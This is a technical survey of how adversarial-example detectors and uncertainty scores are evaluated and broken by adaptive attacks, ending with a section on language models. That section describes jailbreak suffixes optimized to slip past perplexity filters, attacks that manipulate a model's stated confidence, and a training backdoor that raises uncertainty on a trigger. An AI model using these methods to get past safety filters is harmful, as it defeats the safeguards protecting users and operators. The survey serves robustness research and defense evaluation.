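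Using feature variance removes one of the attacker's shortcuts. A confident prediction forces the variance of the class probabilities to be small, but the features behind it can still vary, so the attacker would also have to lower the feature variance. That may not be difficult, because feature variance doesn't pass through softmax and so avoids the flat gradients that made Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout fail. LiBRe's training doesn't include attacks that lower feature variance.

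### Training a detector against adaptive attacks

In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) trained a detector on attacks designed to fool it. The detector is a second neural network that classifies images as altered or unaltered, not an uncertainty score. They left the original classifier unchanged. At each training step, they used orthogonal projected gradient descent to search for images that fool both networks, then trained the detector to recognize those images.

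Before this training, the detectors separated ordinary PGD examples from natural images perfectly but usually failed against adaptive attacks. At a false positive rate of 5%, the orthogonal and selective attacks succeeded between 84% and 99% of the time, averaged over six detectors on each of three image collections. After the training, these averages fell to between 0% and 2%. The detectors also worked well on attacks against classifiers they hadn't trained with.

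This defense did face attacks on its own score, including the selective attack, which it hadn't seen in training. However, the results suggest that the attacks weren't working properly. The figures after training are for a limit of 16/255 per pixel. When Lapid and colleagues tightened the limit, the attacks generally did better, succeeding up to 17% of the time. An attacker allowed to change each pixel by 16/255 can always choose a smaller change, so the true success rate at 16/255 must be at least as high as at any smaller limit.

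The search took coarse steps of 0.03, almost half the limit of 0.063, which makes small adjustments difficult. The attacker's loss also leveled off after a few steps, at a much higher value than before the training. Lapid and colleagues saw this as a sign of robustness, but a loss can also level off because the gradient has vanished, as it had in Carbone and colleagues' Bayesian networks. The detectors clearly learned to stop the attack they trained on, but it is much less certain whether they would stop one with smaller steps or a different loss.

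An uncertainty score could be trained in the same way. Malinin and Gales noted that stronger, iterative attacks could replace FGSM in training their Prior Networks, although this would be much slower.

### Restoring uncertainty in CLIP

*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* also tried to prevent the drop in CLIP's predictive entropy that ordinary attacks had caused on most of the 16 datasets. CLIP scores each class by the similarity between an image and a short description, such as "This is a photo of a dog". The study turns these similarities $s_k$, which lie between −1 and 1, into Dirichlet parameters:

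$$\alpha_k = \exp\!\left(\frac{s_k + 1}{0.07}\right)$$

It then retrains CLIP's image encoder on PGD examples. One term of the loss rewards the right label. The other is the KL divergence from the Dirichlet for the altered image to the Dirichlet for the original, the direction Malinin and Gales recommended.

Malinin and Gales wanted the network to be much less certain about an altered image. This loss instead trains it to keep its uncertainty the same as before the alteration, which is closer to what Kopetzki and colleagues had argued for. If the training worked perfectly, a detector couldn't distinguish the altered image from the original, but detection would be unnecessary because the network would give the same answer for both.

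In practice, the training partly worked. The model's entropy fell less under attack, and its uncertainty predicted its mistakes better than in the other retrained versions compared. Average accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, rose from 0.5% to 30.6% when each pixel could change by up to 1/255. Accuracy on natural images fell from 64.5% to 54.2%. The best competing method was about as accurate under attack (30.5%) but less accurate on natural images (49.9%).

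Copying the original image's uncertainty helps only if that uncertainty was sensible. On satellite images, the retrained model got 2.3% right under AutoAttack, while another method got 11.4%. The study attributes such failures to images that differ too much from CLIP's original training images.

All the test attacks, including two that the study describes as adaptive, aimed to reduce accuracy. None tried to lower the retrained model's entropy. Since the model still misclassified roughly 69% of the attacked images, an attacker could start from one of those mistakes and use the remaining steps to make the model more certain of it.

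## How can a claim of reliable detection be checked?

Many of the detectors described so far looked strong until someone attacked them properly, and a few have never been tested against an attack on the score they rely on. A detection rate means little unless we know how hard the attacker tried. One way to check a claim is to build the best attack possible and watch for signs that the attack isn't working. Another is to check what else the claim implies. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that a robust detector can be used to build a robust classifier. If a detector's results imply an implausibly good classifier, the attacks used to test it were probably too weak.

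### What a proper attack involves

After breaking ten detectors in 2017, Carlini and Wagner gave designers advice on evaluation, and noted that most of the papers they had examined followed none of it. They recommended testing with strong iterative attacks, because most detectors that stop FGSM and JSMA fail against stronger attacks. They also recommended attacking the detector together with the classifier, by minimizing a function that is lowest when an image fools both. Designers should report the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, test on more than MNIST, and release their code. The code for seven of the ten detectors had not been released, even on request.

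One of the ten defenses shows why an attack has to take the detector into account. It blurred each image slightly before classifying it, which undid 80% of the low-confidence examples that Carlini and Wagner made without accounting for the blur. But blurring works like an extra layer at the start of the network, and when Carlini and Wagner attacked the network with that layer included, they needed no more distortion than before.

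Designers took much of this advice. Almost none tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry nevertheless broke all thirteen recent defenses they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, using only known techniques. Many designers had reused an attack that had beaten some earlier defense, without adapting it to their own. The four researchers argued that no fixed attack can show that a defense is robust, since for any attack someone can build a defense that stops it but isn't robust.

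### Getting the attacker's goal right

Two of the thirteen defenses worked much like uncertainty detectors, but used random noise in place of dropout. In one, the defender adds noise to the image and measures how much of its lead the predicted class loses. For the predicted class $y$, another class $i$ and random noise $\delta$, the score is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[Z(x+\delta)_i - Z(x+\delta)_y\big]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{Z(x)_y - Z(x)_i}_{s_2}$$

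Here $s_2$ is the lead without noise, and $s_1$ is the negative of the average lead with noise. If a natural image has a lead of 10 that noise reduces to 9, its score is 1. Carlini and Wagner's attack leaves an image close to the decision boundary, where noise might turn a lead of 0.5 into a deficit of 6, for a score of 6.5. PGD produces very large leads, and an image whose lead falls from 30 to 12 scores 18. The detector catches both attacks because noise reduces their leads much more than it reduces a natural image's.

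The designers had also tried PGD combined with expectation over transformation, which averages over the noise. This makes the error survive noise but does nothing to stop the lead from growing too large. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* changed the goal instead. The attacker picks a natural image $x_t$ from another class and minimizes

$$\|Z(x') - Z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

so that the altered image ends up with ordinary logits. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples. Averaging the same objective over the noise reduced that to 0%, which is lower than the rate at which the detector rejected natural images. The designers had reported catching 71.4% of attacks at the same limit of 8/255.

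The method should also work on detectors that use dropout, because an image whose logits match those of a natural image under every dropout pattern also has that image's variance, entropy and mutual information. The method may not work on networks trained on adversarial examples, because it is hard to match another image's logits on these networks.

The other noise-based detector applied two tests. The prediction had to be stable under noise, which rules out images near the boundary, and a few gradient steps had to be enough to change it, which rules out images far from the boundary. The designers attacked the detector with a sum of four loss terms, which is very hard to minimize. Tramèr and his co-authors used a simpler method. They made a very confident adversarial example, then searched the straight line between it and the original image for a point that passed both tests. This reduced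 accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with no detections. The attack does almost exactly what an earlier section argued an attacker could do, which is to find ordinary uncertainty somewhere between the boundary and points far beyond it.

An attack can also minimize its loss and still fail to evade the detector, because the loss measures the wrong thing. A third detector used a separate network for each class to judge whether an image belonged to that class. Its designers tested it with an attack that fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the networks for the wrong classes. But only the network for the class that the classifier now predicts determines whether the image passes, and the attack could raise a different network's score. Targeting each wrong class in turn fixed this and reduced accuracy under attack from 30% to 11% at a false positive rate of 5%. Malinin and Gales's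 test of Prior Networks had a similar flaw, since it matched class probabilities when the detector measured mutual information.

### Gradients that lead nowhere

An attack with the right goal can still fail if the gradient gives it no useful direction, even when adversarial examples exist nearby. Athalye and colleagues called such gradients obfuscated. They can arise by accident, as with the coding errors that Feng and colleagues found in evaluations of Bayesian networks. One of the thirteen defenses applied an exponential and then a logarithm to its outputs. The two operations cancel mathematically, but they made the gradients unstable, and removing them let the attack succeed.

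Another defense deliberately made its gradients uninformative. Each layer kept only its largest activations and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image then changes which activations survive, and the output jumps. The gradient describes only the flat stretch between two jumps. A version also trained on adversarial examples had a reported accuracy of 50.0% under attack. Tramèr and his co-authors reduced that accuracy to 0.16% by estimating the average slope around the image from 20,000 random shifts at each step of their attack.

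Some components have no gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the real component to compute the output but used a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. The variation ratio, for example, counts votes among sampled networks and is flat almost everywhere, so an attacker could take gradients through the class probabilities instead. This method is reliable only when the substitute behaves much like the original.

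Several signs suggest that an attack has failed for reasons of this kind:

- The attack does worse when the limit is larger, as happened with the detectors that Lapid and colleagues retrained.
- Random noise does more damage than the gradient, as it did on Carbone and colleagues' Bayesian network.
- The attack still fails at an enormous limit. One of the thirteen defenses kept some accuracy on MNIST when the attacker could change every pixel by 0.5, enough to erase the digit.
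- Knowing about the defense hardly helps. One defense averaged predictions over mixtures of the input with other images. It had 63.4% accuracy against an unaware attacker and about 57% against its designers' adaptive attack. A better attack left 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network with no defense.
- Two standard losses give very different results. With the noise detector that rejected images on both sides, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with one loss and over 32% with another. The cause was that the designers' version of PGD left out the step that takes the sign of the gradient.

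Enlarging the perturbation limit is the most useful of these checks because it requires no knowledge of the defense. If a designer reports the attack's success rates at a series of increasing limits and they don't climb to 100%, the attack is broken. Reaching 100% at least rules out the crudest failures.

The absence of these signs proves nothing. The detector still caught 60% of the examples in Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout variance, and a less persistent researcher might have published that as a success for the detector.

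Randomized detectors also need to be tested on repeated submissions of the same image. One randomized classifier among the thirteen misclassified unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time by chance alone. If a dropout detector accepts an adversarial image on one try in ten, an attacker who can try ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through.

### Can software do the attacking?

Designing a new attack for every defense takes expert time, and few people do it. In 2020 the standard automated tool, AutoAttack, only partly succeeded against two defenses that Tramèr and his co-authors broke completely, and it couldn't be applied directly to detectors. Tramèr's team concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

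Automated attacks can now use language models, which can read about a defense before attacking it. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), from researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, is a benchmark of 75 published defenses. For each one, a language model agent receives the paper and code and must produce images that defeat the defense. Scoring is simple because anyone can run the defense on the images and check whether they defeat it.

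In March 2025, the researchers' own agent succeeded on 13% of what they call "real world" defenses. Models have become much more capable since, so the figure is probably out of date. Designers could run such an agent before publishing, because a successful attack would disprove a claim of reliable detection with little effort, although a failed one wouldn't show that the detector is safe.

### A dropout detector for landmines

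Researchers still propose detectors based on dropout uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025) trained a network to sort images into grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets, and measured the variance of its outputs over 100 dropout runs. (UXO means unexploded ordnance.) They worried that someone could disguise a mine with a pattern on its surface.

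Lekhak and colleagues tested the detector against FGSM and ordinary PGD, neither of which is designed to lower the uncertainty, so they did not test it against an adaptive attacker. They showed results for a single image, whose uncertainty was 0.222 before the attack, between 0.278 and 0.555 after FGSM, and 2.454 and 5.614 after two PGD attacks. They set no threshold and gave no false positive rate.

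The paper's own examples suggest that a threshold would be hard to choose. One noisy but unattacked image, which the network classified correctly, had an uncertainty of 0.839. Any threshold that accepts this image also accepts all three FGSM examples.

The PGD values are also too large to be variances of class probabilities, which always add up to less than 1. They probably come from the logits. With dropout only before the last layer, as in this network, the variance of a logit is

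$$\mathrm{Var}(Z_i) = \frac{r}{1-r}\sum_j w_{ij}^2 h_j^2$$

where $r$ is the dropout rate, $h_j$ are the activations entering the last layer and $w_{ij}$ are its weights. Doubling every activation makes the variance four times as large, even if all the runs agree on the answer. PGD tends to produce large logits, so the high scores may reflect their size and not any disagreement. That would explain why PGD raised the uncertainty here, when the longer BIM attack had lowered it in Feinman and colleagues' tests. An attacker could then avoid detection by stopping soon after the answer changes.

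Lekhak and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and acknowledge that the approach may not work against every attack. Their evidence is limited to two standard attacks, which raised this score on one image.

### A statistical test on batches

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD* (Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection), test batches of images instead of single ones. The defender checks whether each incoming batch differs from a reference set of natural images. USAD combines two comparisons, both using the activations of the network's last hidden layer, which the study calls features.

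One test compares how spread out the features are in the two sets. A similarity function equals 1 when two images have identical features and falls toward 0 as the features move apart. The spread $V$ of a batch is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of its images, and the test statistic is $(V_X - V_Y)^2$, where $X$ is the reference set and $Y$ is the incoming batch. For the other test, the defender adds faint noise to each image 200 times, records how its features vary together, and checks whether these patterns differ between the two sets.

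To set the threshold, the defender pools the batch with the reference set, splits the pool at random many times and recomputes the statistic for each split. The test raises an alarm if the original statistic is higher than about 95% of the recomputed values. This guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 5% on natural batches if they come from the same source as the reference set. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of ordinary photographs, the spread test raised an alarm on 9.75% of batches and the noise test on 7.77%.

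Unlike the landmine detector, USAD was tested against an adaptive attacker with full access to the classifier and the detector. The attack maximized the classifier's error minus the detector's statistic. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 batches that triggered an alarm when every image was adversarial and each pixel could change by up to 4/255.

| Test | Attack | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
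|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spread | Adaptive | 18.6% | 32.6% | 61.4% |
| Noise | PGD | 48.6% | 82.8% | 100% |
| Noise | Adaptive | 38.8% | 71.4% | 91.4% |
| Combined | PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Combined | Adaptive | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

The combined test appeared very strong against a weak attack. The attack took only five steps, each a fifth of the limit, which left little room to cross the decision boundary and then turn back toward ordinary features. It also had no adjustable weight to balance the classifier's error against the detector's statistic. A weight that suits the spread statistic is unlikely to suit the combined one, because the spread statistic can't exceed 1, while the combined statistic is scaled by how much its parts vary on natural batches and can be far larger.

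Zhou and colleagues also ran a longer attack, based on Carlini and Wagner's, with 200 steps per image. Against this attack, the combined test caught 44.8% of batches of 50, less than half the rate in the table. They present this as a good result because a recent detector that judges single images caught none of the examples.

The detection rate may have dropped partly because the changes were small. Their average L2 distortion was 0.072, whereas changing every color value by 4/255 would give 0.87. Small changes are harder for this test to detect even when the attack ignores the detector. The test caught only 29.8% of batches from such an attack, AutoAttack, when it could change each pixel by at most 1/255. The longer attack still succeeded, because the images fooled the classifier and most of the batches passed the test. It also used fixed weights instead of searching for good ones, so a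 better attack might lower the detection rate further.

An attacker can also evade a batch test without any optimization, by hiding a few adversarial images among natural ones. If a share $\eta$ of the batch is adversarial, the difference that the test looks for shrinks roughly in proportion to $\eta$, and the sample needed to detect it grows as $1/\eta^2$. Halving the share therefore requires about four times the sample. Longer batches help less than one might expect, because with $n$ reference images and $m$ incoming ones the effective sample size is

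$$N = \frac{nm}{n+m}$$

which can never exceed $n$. With 100 reference images, going from 50 incoming images to 1,000 raises $N$ only from 33 to 91.

Zhou and colleagues' measurements follow this pattern. With ordinary PGD, a limit of 8/255 and batches of 1,000 images, the combined test caught 96.1% of batches containing 100 adversarial images, 39.6% of those containing 50 and 11.1% of those containing 20. The last figure isn't far above the 5% false alarm rate. USAD could help detect a large campaign of attacks, but it offers little protection against someone who needs only one image to get through. Zhou and colleagues don't propose it as a replacement for detectors that judge single images.

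### Turning a detector into a classifier

Attacking a detector takes skill and time, and failure is always ambiguous. Tramèr's check needs only the published numbers.

He counts a detector as robust on an image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it accepts $x$ and labels it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels each altered version within $\epsilon$. If a detector is robust in this sense on 90% of images, then by the theorem we can build a classifier from it that never rejects anything and that, for at least 90% of images, correctly labels every altered version within $\epsilon/2$.

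The classifier works as follows on an input $\hat x$, which an attacker may have altered:

1. Run the detector. If it accepts $\hat x$, give its label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search for any image within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ that it accepts, and give that image's label. If there is none, guess.

To see why this works, take an image $x$ on which the detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$, and an altered version $\hat x$ at most $\epsilon/2$ away. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, its label is right, because $\hat x$ is well within $\epsilon$. If it rejects $\hat x$, the search can't come up empty, because the original $x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other image $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality

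$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

so $x'$ is also within $\epsilon$ of the original, and the detector's label for it is right too.

Suppose a detector is robust at 8/255 and one pixel in an image has a value of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255. An attacker limited to 4/255 raises the pixel to 104, and the detector rejects the image. The classifier then searches values within 4 of 104, from 100 to 108. This range includes the original value and extends no more than 8 from it, so every image that the search can accept has the right label. If the attacker could raise the pixel by 6, to 106, the search would also have to extend by 6 to be sure of reaching the original. It could then reach 112, which is 12 away from the original, where the detector might accept an image with the wrong label.

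Tramèr points out that the same relationship holds for error-correcting codes. If we send every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because two flips can't turn 000 into 111 or 111 into 000. But the receiver can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing whichever of 000 and 111 is closer to what arrived.

### The converse

A classifier that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ yields a detector that is robust at distance $\epsilon$. The detector searches within $\epsilon/2$ of the input for any image that the classifier labels differently. It rejects the input if it finds one and otherwise returns the classifier's label.

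If the classifier is robust within $\epsilon/2$ of the original $x$, this detector can't accept a wrong label for any $\hat x$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$. It would accept one only if the classifier gave that wrong label to everything within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$, including the point halfway between $\hat x$ and $x$. But that point is also within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, where the classifier gives the right label. The argument needs a halfway point, which always exists under the L2 and L-infinity norms.

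Building a detector from a classifier lowers accuracy on natural images. The detector rejects every natural image that has a neighbor the classifier labels differently, so its accuracy on these images is only as high as the classifier's accuracy under attack. A classifier built from a detector is at least as accurate on natural images as the detector.

### What fourteen detectors implied

The theorem lets us compare claims about detectors with results from robust classification, a much better tested field. For example, a claim that a detector is 90% robust at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 implies that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of, trained without extra data, had about 79% at 4/255.

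He applied this test to 14 published detectors. Where the designers had reported only error rates, he used the bound

$$\text{robust accuracy} \ge 1 - (\text{false positive rate} + \text{false negative rate} + \text{classifier's error rate})$$

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was far better than any that existed. The table shows eight results from seven of the 14, with the two exceptions at the bottom.

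| Detector | Images | Limit tested | Implied accuracy at half the limit | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| One network per class | CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
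| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | MNIST | L2, 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |
| Noise and logits | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | L-infinity, 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |

Most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated those results as if they held against every attack. Some of the designers had claimed less than that, but a user would need a detector that works against every attack.

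Raghuram and colleagues used an adaptive attack, but their results still aren't credible. Their perturbation limit of 8.9 on MNIST is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could replace one digit with another, producing a natural image that no detector could rightly flag, and their attack must have missed this option.

Passing the test doesn't show that a detector works. The detector based on noise and logits is one of the two exceptions, yet the logit-matching attack reduced its detection rate to 0%.

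The same arithmetic applies to more recent claims. After Lapid and colleagues retrained their detectors, adaptive attacks limited to 16/255 succeeded at most 2% of the time on average, with a false positive rate of 5%. Those rates imply that a classifier could be built whose accuracy at 8/255 is about 93% minus its ordinary error rate. On CIFAR-10, the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached only 79% at 4/255. The implied accuracy would be a breakthrough, which is another reason to suspect that the attacks were too weak.

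The case of Malinin and Gales's Prior Network is less clear-cut. Its joint success rate and false positive rate were both 0.25 at a limit of 30/255. If its ordinary error rate was near the 7.5% they gave for such a network, the implied accuracy at 15/255 is at least 42.5%. The best classifier in the survey had 44% accuracy at 13/255, and its accuracy can't be higher at 15/255. Training on single-step attacks would therefore have matched or beaten the state of the art, which is surprising but not absurd.

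We can't apply this check to many uncertainty detectors because their designers report only a ROC-AUC, which doesn't give the detector's error rate at any particular threshold. The check also doesn't apply to batch tests, since the theorem concerns decisions about single images. Zhou and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason for testing batches.

### What the slow search leaves open

The classifier in the theorem isn't practical. Searching for an accepted image near the input is a hard optimization problem when the detector is a neural network, and the proof assumes that the search never misses one. A very good detector could therefore exist even though we have failed to build very good *fast* classifiers, and Tramèr's survey doesn't prove that any of the 12 claims is false.

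Tramèr gives reasons to doubt that unlimited computation would help much. Theoretical work on a simplified problem found that robust classification needs more training data, however much computation is available. In practice, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% accuracy under attack on the training images, so the difficulty is generalizing to new images. The theorem's classifier needs no more data than the detector did, and it uses the extra computation only after training, when classifying inputs, so it is even less likely to lead to a breakthrough. Computation is the obstacle in some artificial problems, but Tramèr thinks this is unlikely for photographs, since people easily recognize slightly altered ones.

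A designer can still maintain that a detector works and that the slow classifier would too. Tramèr argues that the designer should then claim both and expect the scrutiny that a breakthrough in robust classification would receive.

### Detectors with proofs

Certified defenses offer a way to test whether detection is much easier than classification, because a weak attack can't inflate a proven accuracy. If detection were much easier, certified detectors should do much better than the theorem suggests.

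A certified detector published in 2021 tolerated changes twice as large as the best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison did, with almost the same proven accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's proven accuracy was 39% for changes of up to 4/255 and 33% for changes of up to 8/255. The detector's was 37% for changes of up to 8/255 and 32% for changes of up to 16/255.

The theorem does not guarantee this agreement, because slow computation can help with certification. Given enough time, one could check every possible alteration of an image and certify a classifier that no fast method can. A certified classifier also gives a fast version of the converse, in which the detector accepts an input only if it can prove that the classifier's answer is the same everywhere within $\epsilon/2$ of that input. This detector may reject some inputs unnecessarily, because the proof can fail even when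 the answer is constant.

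## Do the same attacks work on language models?

Language models can also be confidently wrong, and developers use uncertainty scores to catch the models' mistakes or flag suspicious prompts. Attackers have beaten several of these scores by optimizing against them, but the evidence is less complete than for image classifiers. Researchers have run adaptive attacks on perplexity filters, which reject improbable text, since 2023. Attacks on a model's stated confidence have mostly lowered it, although evading a detector requires raising it. There are few public tests of adaptive attacks on the entropy of sampled answers.

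### Odd prompts and unsure answers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a text of $n$ tokens, the perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Gibberish has a very high perplexity. Filters compute perplexity on the prompt, so it measures how odd the input is, much as density scores do for images.

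Other scores measure how unsure the model is of its *answer*. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several. The simplest uses the probabilities the model gave the tokens it wrote, or the entropy of its prediction at each token. But a model can be unsure how to phrase an answer without being unsure of the answer itself.

Semantic entropy deals with this by sampling several answers to the same question and grouping those that mean the same thing. The version in *ShED-HD* (2025) puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If $n_k$ of the $N$ answers fall into group $k$, the semantic entropy is

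$$H = -\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N} \log \frac{n_k}{N}$$

If a model names Paris in seven of ten answers and Lyon in the other three, the semantic entropy is 0.61. If all ten name Paris, it is zero. Differences in wording don't affect either result. This version uses only the text of the answers, so it also works when the provider hides the probabilities.

Stated confidence is a number or a word, such as "80%" or "high", that the model writes when asked how sure it is. It is easy to obtain, but it is generated text and may not match the model's token probabilities.

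A prompt can have high perplexity but produce low answer uncertainty, or the reverse. A model can assign nearly all its probability to one continuation of a gibberish prompt, yet spread it over several answers to an ordinary exam question. A perplexity filter would reject the gibberish and accept the exam question, and a detector based on answer uncertainty would do the opposite.

### Perplexity filters

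*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested perplexity filters on five chat models with six or seven billion parameters. The attack added 20 tokens, chosen by an automated search, to requests that the models should refuse. One filter measured the perplexity of the whole prompt, and the other checked it in windows of ten tokens. Each filter's threshold was the highest value it measured on the same requests without the added tokens. At most 1% of the attacks passed the first filter, and none passed the second.

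Checking perplexity in windows helps because ordinary text can lower the average for a prompt that contains a short stretch of gibberish. For example, a prompt might have 80 ordinary tokens with an average negative log probability of 3 and 20 gibberish tokens with an average of 10. The average for the whole prompt is 4.4, which gives a perplexity of only 81, but a window inside the gibberish has a perplexity of about 22,000.

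Jain and colleagues then added the perplexity to the attacker's loss, using the same kind of weighted sum as attacks on image detectors. With a weight of 0.1 on perplexity, nearly all the attacks passed the whole-prompt filter, but many no longer made the model comply. Larger weights made the attack ineffective. Shortening the added text to ten tokens worked best. The model then complied 52% of the time, and 32% of the attacks passed the windowed filter, so at most 32% can have both passed that filter and made the model comply.

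The defender did much better here than in most adaptive tests on images. But the whole-prompt filter also rejected 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter rejected 9%. Jain and colleagues considered dropping one in ten harmless requests untenable. They attributed the filters' success to weak search methods for text and left open whether better methods would defeat the filters.

Better attacks did work on language models. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), perplexity perfectly separated ordinary attacks from natural prompts, but an adaptive attack produced prompts with a perplexity well below that of natural ones. Similarly, the longer BIM attack on images left a network more certain about altered images than about natural ones.

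*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) reports an attack whose loss has no perplexity term, and so no weight to tune. Its search discards any candidate prompt that the filter would reject. The attack succeeded against Llama-2-7B, a model with strong safety training, behind a windowed filter that accepted 99.9% of ordinary text. Each search was limited to 10,000 steps.

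Some attacks produce readable text without being designed to lower its perplexity. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), one such attack raised the highest perplexity in any window of text for only 2 of 21 inputs. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced gibberish but poorly against one that produced readable text. Code, web addresses and mathematics also tend to have high perplexity, so a strict filter would reject many legitimate inputs.

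### Stated confidence

An attacker may not need to manipulate stated confidence. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) compared a model's answers on ordinary film reviews with its answers on adversarial versions written by other researchers. Accuracy fell, but stated confidence fell by at most 5%, which is little for a detector to pick up. As they deleted more words from a question, the answers changed more often, but average confidence changed by less than 15% even when most of the words were gone.

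The next experiments attacked the stated confidence directly. They covered Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, three question sets and four ways of asking for confidence, with up to 200 questions per combination. One attack made random word changes and kept those that lowered the stated confidence. It succeeded on 42.5% of questions after about nine attempts each, with an average drop of 17.6 percentage points. It also changed 42% of the answers that had been right. On GPT-4o, a stronger model, the same attack lowered confidence on 37.9% of questions, by 11.1 points on average.

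All these attacks lowered confidence, which would make a detector reject good answers. An attacker who wants it to accept a wrong answer has to keep confidence high. Obadinma and Zhu expected attacks that raise confidence to have less effect, because the models were already very confident. This should hardly reassure a defender, since the detector would accept a wrong answer that starts with high confidence even if the attacker did nothing to raise it.

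Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) used a model's stated confidence to guide an attack that has access only to the model's text. The attack, described in *Confidence Elicitation*, prompts the model for several guesses and a confidence word for each, then converts them into class probabilities using a Dirichlet distribution, the same kind that Prior Networks produce. It replaces up to five words with synonyms, keeping each replacement that makes the current answer less probable, until the answer changes. SSPAttack, the earlier method in the table, uses only the predicted labels.

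| Model and task | Success, using confidence | Queries per success | Success, SSPAttack | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, film reviews | 19.7% | 26 | 9.7% | 83 |
| Llama-3-8B, news topics | 30.7% | 42 | 26.7% | 153 |
| Llama-3-8B, yes/no questions | 45.7% | 11 | 29.7% | 20 |
| Mistral-7B, film reviews | 17.9% | 25 | 14.1% | 73 |
| Mistral-7B, news topics | 38.3% | 43 | 20.0% | 159 |
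| Mistral-7B, yes/no questions | 39.3% | 11 | 31.0% | 21 |

Asking a model how sure it is therefore makes it easier to attack, because the attacker can use the reply to see which changes are working. The attack normally stops at the first wrong answer, where confidence is usually low, but in one example Formento and colleagues let it continue. The answer changed after two replacements, when the score for the wrong class was 0.78, and the score rose to 0.97 after four. A confident mistake like this can evade a detector, but one example isn't enough to estimate how often an attacker could produce one.

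### Entropy

*Uncertainty Is Fragile* (2024) describes an attack that manipulates entropy by altering the model instead of the input. The attacker uses 2,000 multiple-choice questions to train a backdoor, or hidden behavior, into the model. When a question contains a certain trigger, the model's uncertainty about the answer rises sharply. Because the attacker has to tamper with the training, the result provides little evidence about what someone who can only write prompts could do.

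*DualSentinel* (2026) proposes a detector that treats *low* entropy as the warning sign. An attack that forces a model to write a particular text makes each token overwhelmingly probable, so the entropy stays low and steady over many tokens. A rule that rejected only high entropy would miss such an attack. When the detector finds low, steady entropy, it changes the prompt's meaning and checks whether the text and the entropy pattern persist. But an attacker who knows about the detector could try to keep the entropy within its normal range, as attackers have done with images.

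It is unclear how well semantic entropy would withstand an adaptive attack. Grouping answers by meaning has no useful gradient, but the attacker can raise the probability of one chosen wrong answer. If that probability reaches 0.99, ten sampled answers will all agree about 90% of the time, and the semantic entropy will be zero. The attacker must generate several answers to check each attempt, which slows the search. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduced the number of samples needed by 41% on average, which helps the defender but would also speed up the attacker's checks.

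### Attacking through an image

Many language models now accept images, and an attacker can change an image's pixels by tiny amounts. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, used PGD to change a model's confidence without changing its answer. Their attack has the same goal as Galil and El-Yaniv's ACE, but applies to a whole written answer instead of a class label.

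The experiments covered four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters and three collections of questions about images. The seven confidence scores included token probability and probes, which are small networks that predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer is right. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255 but could not change any word of the answer. It lowered confidence in right answers and raised confidence in wrong ones.

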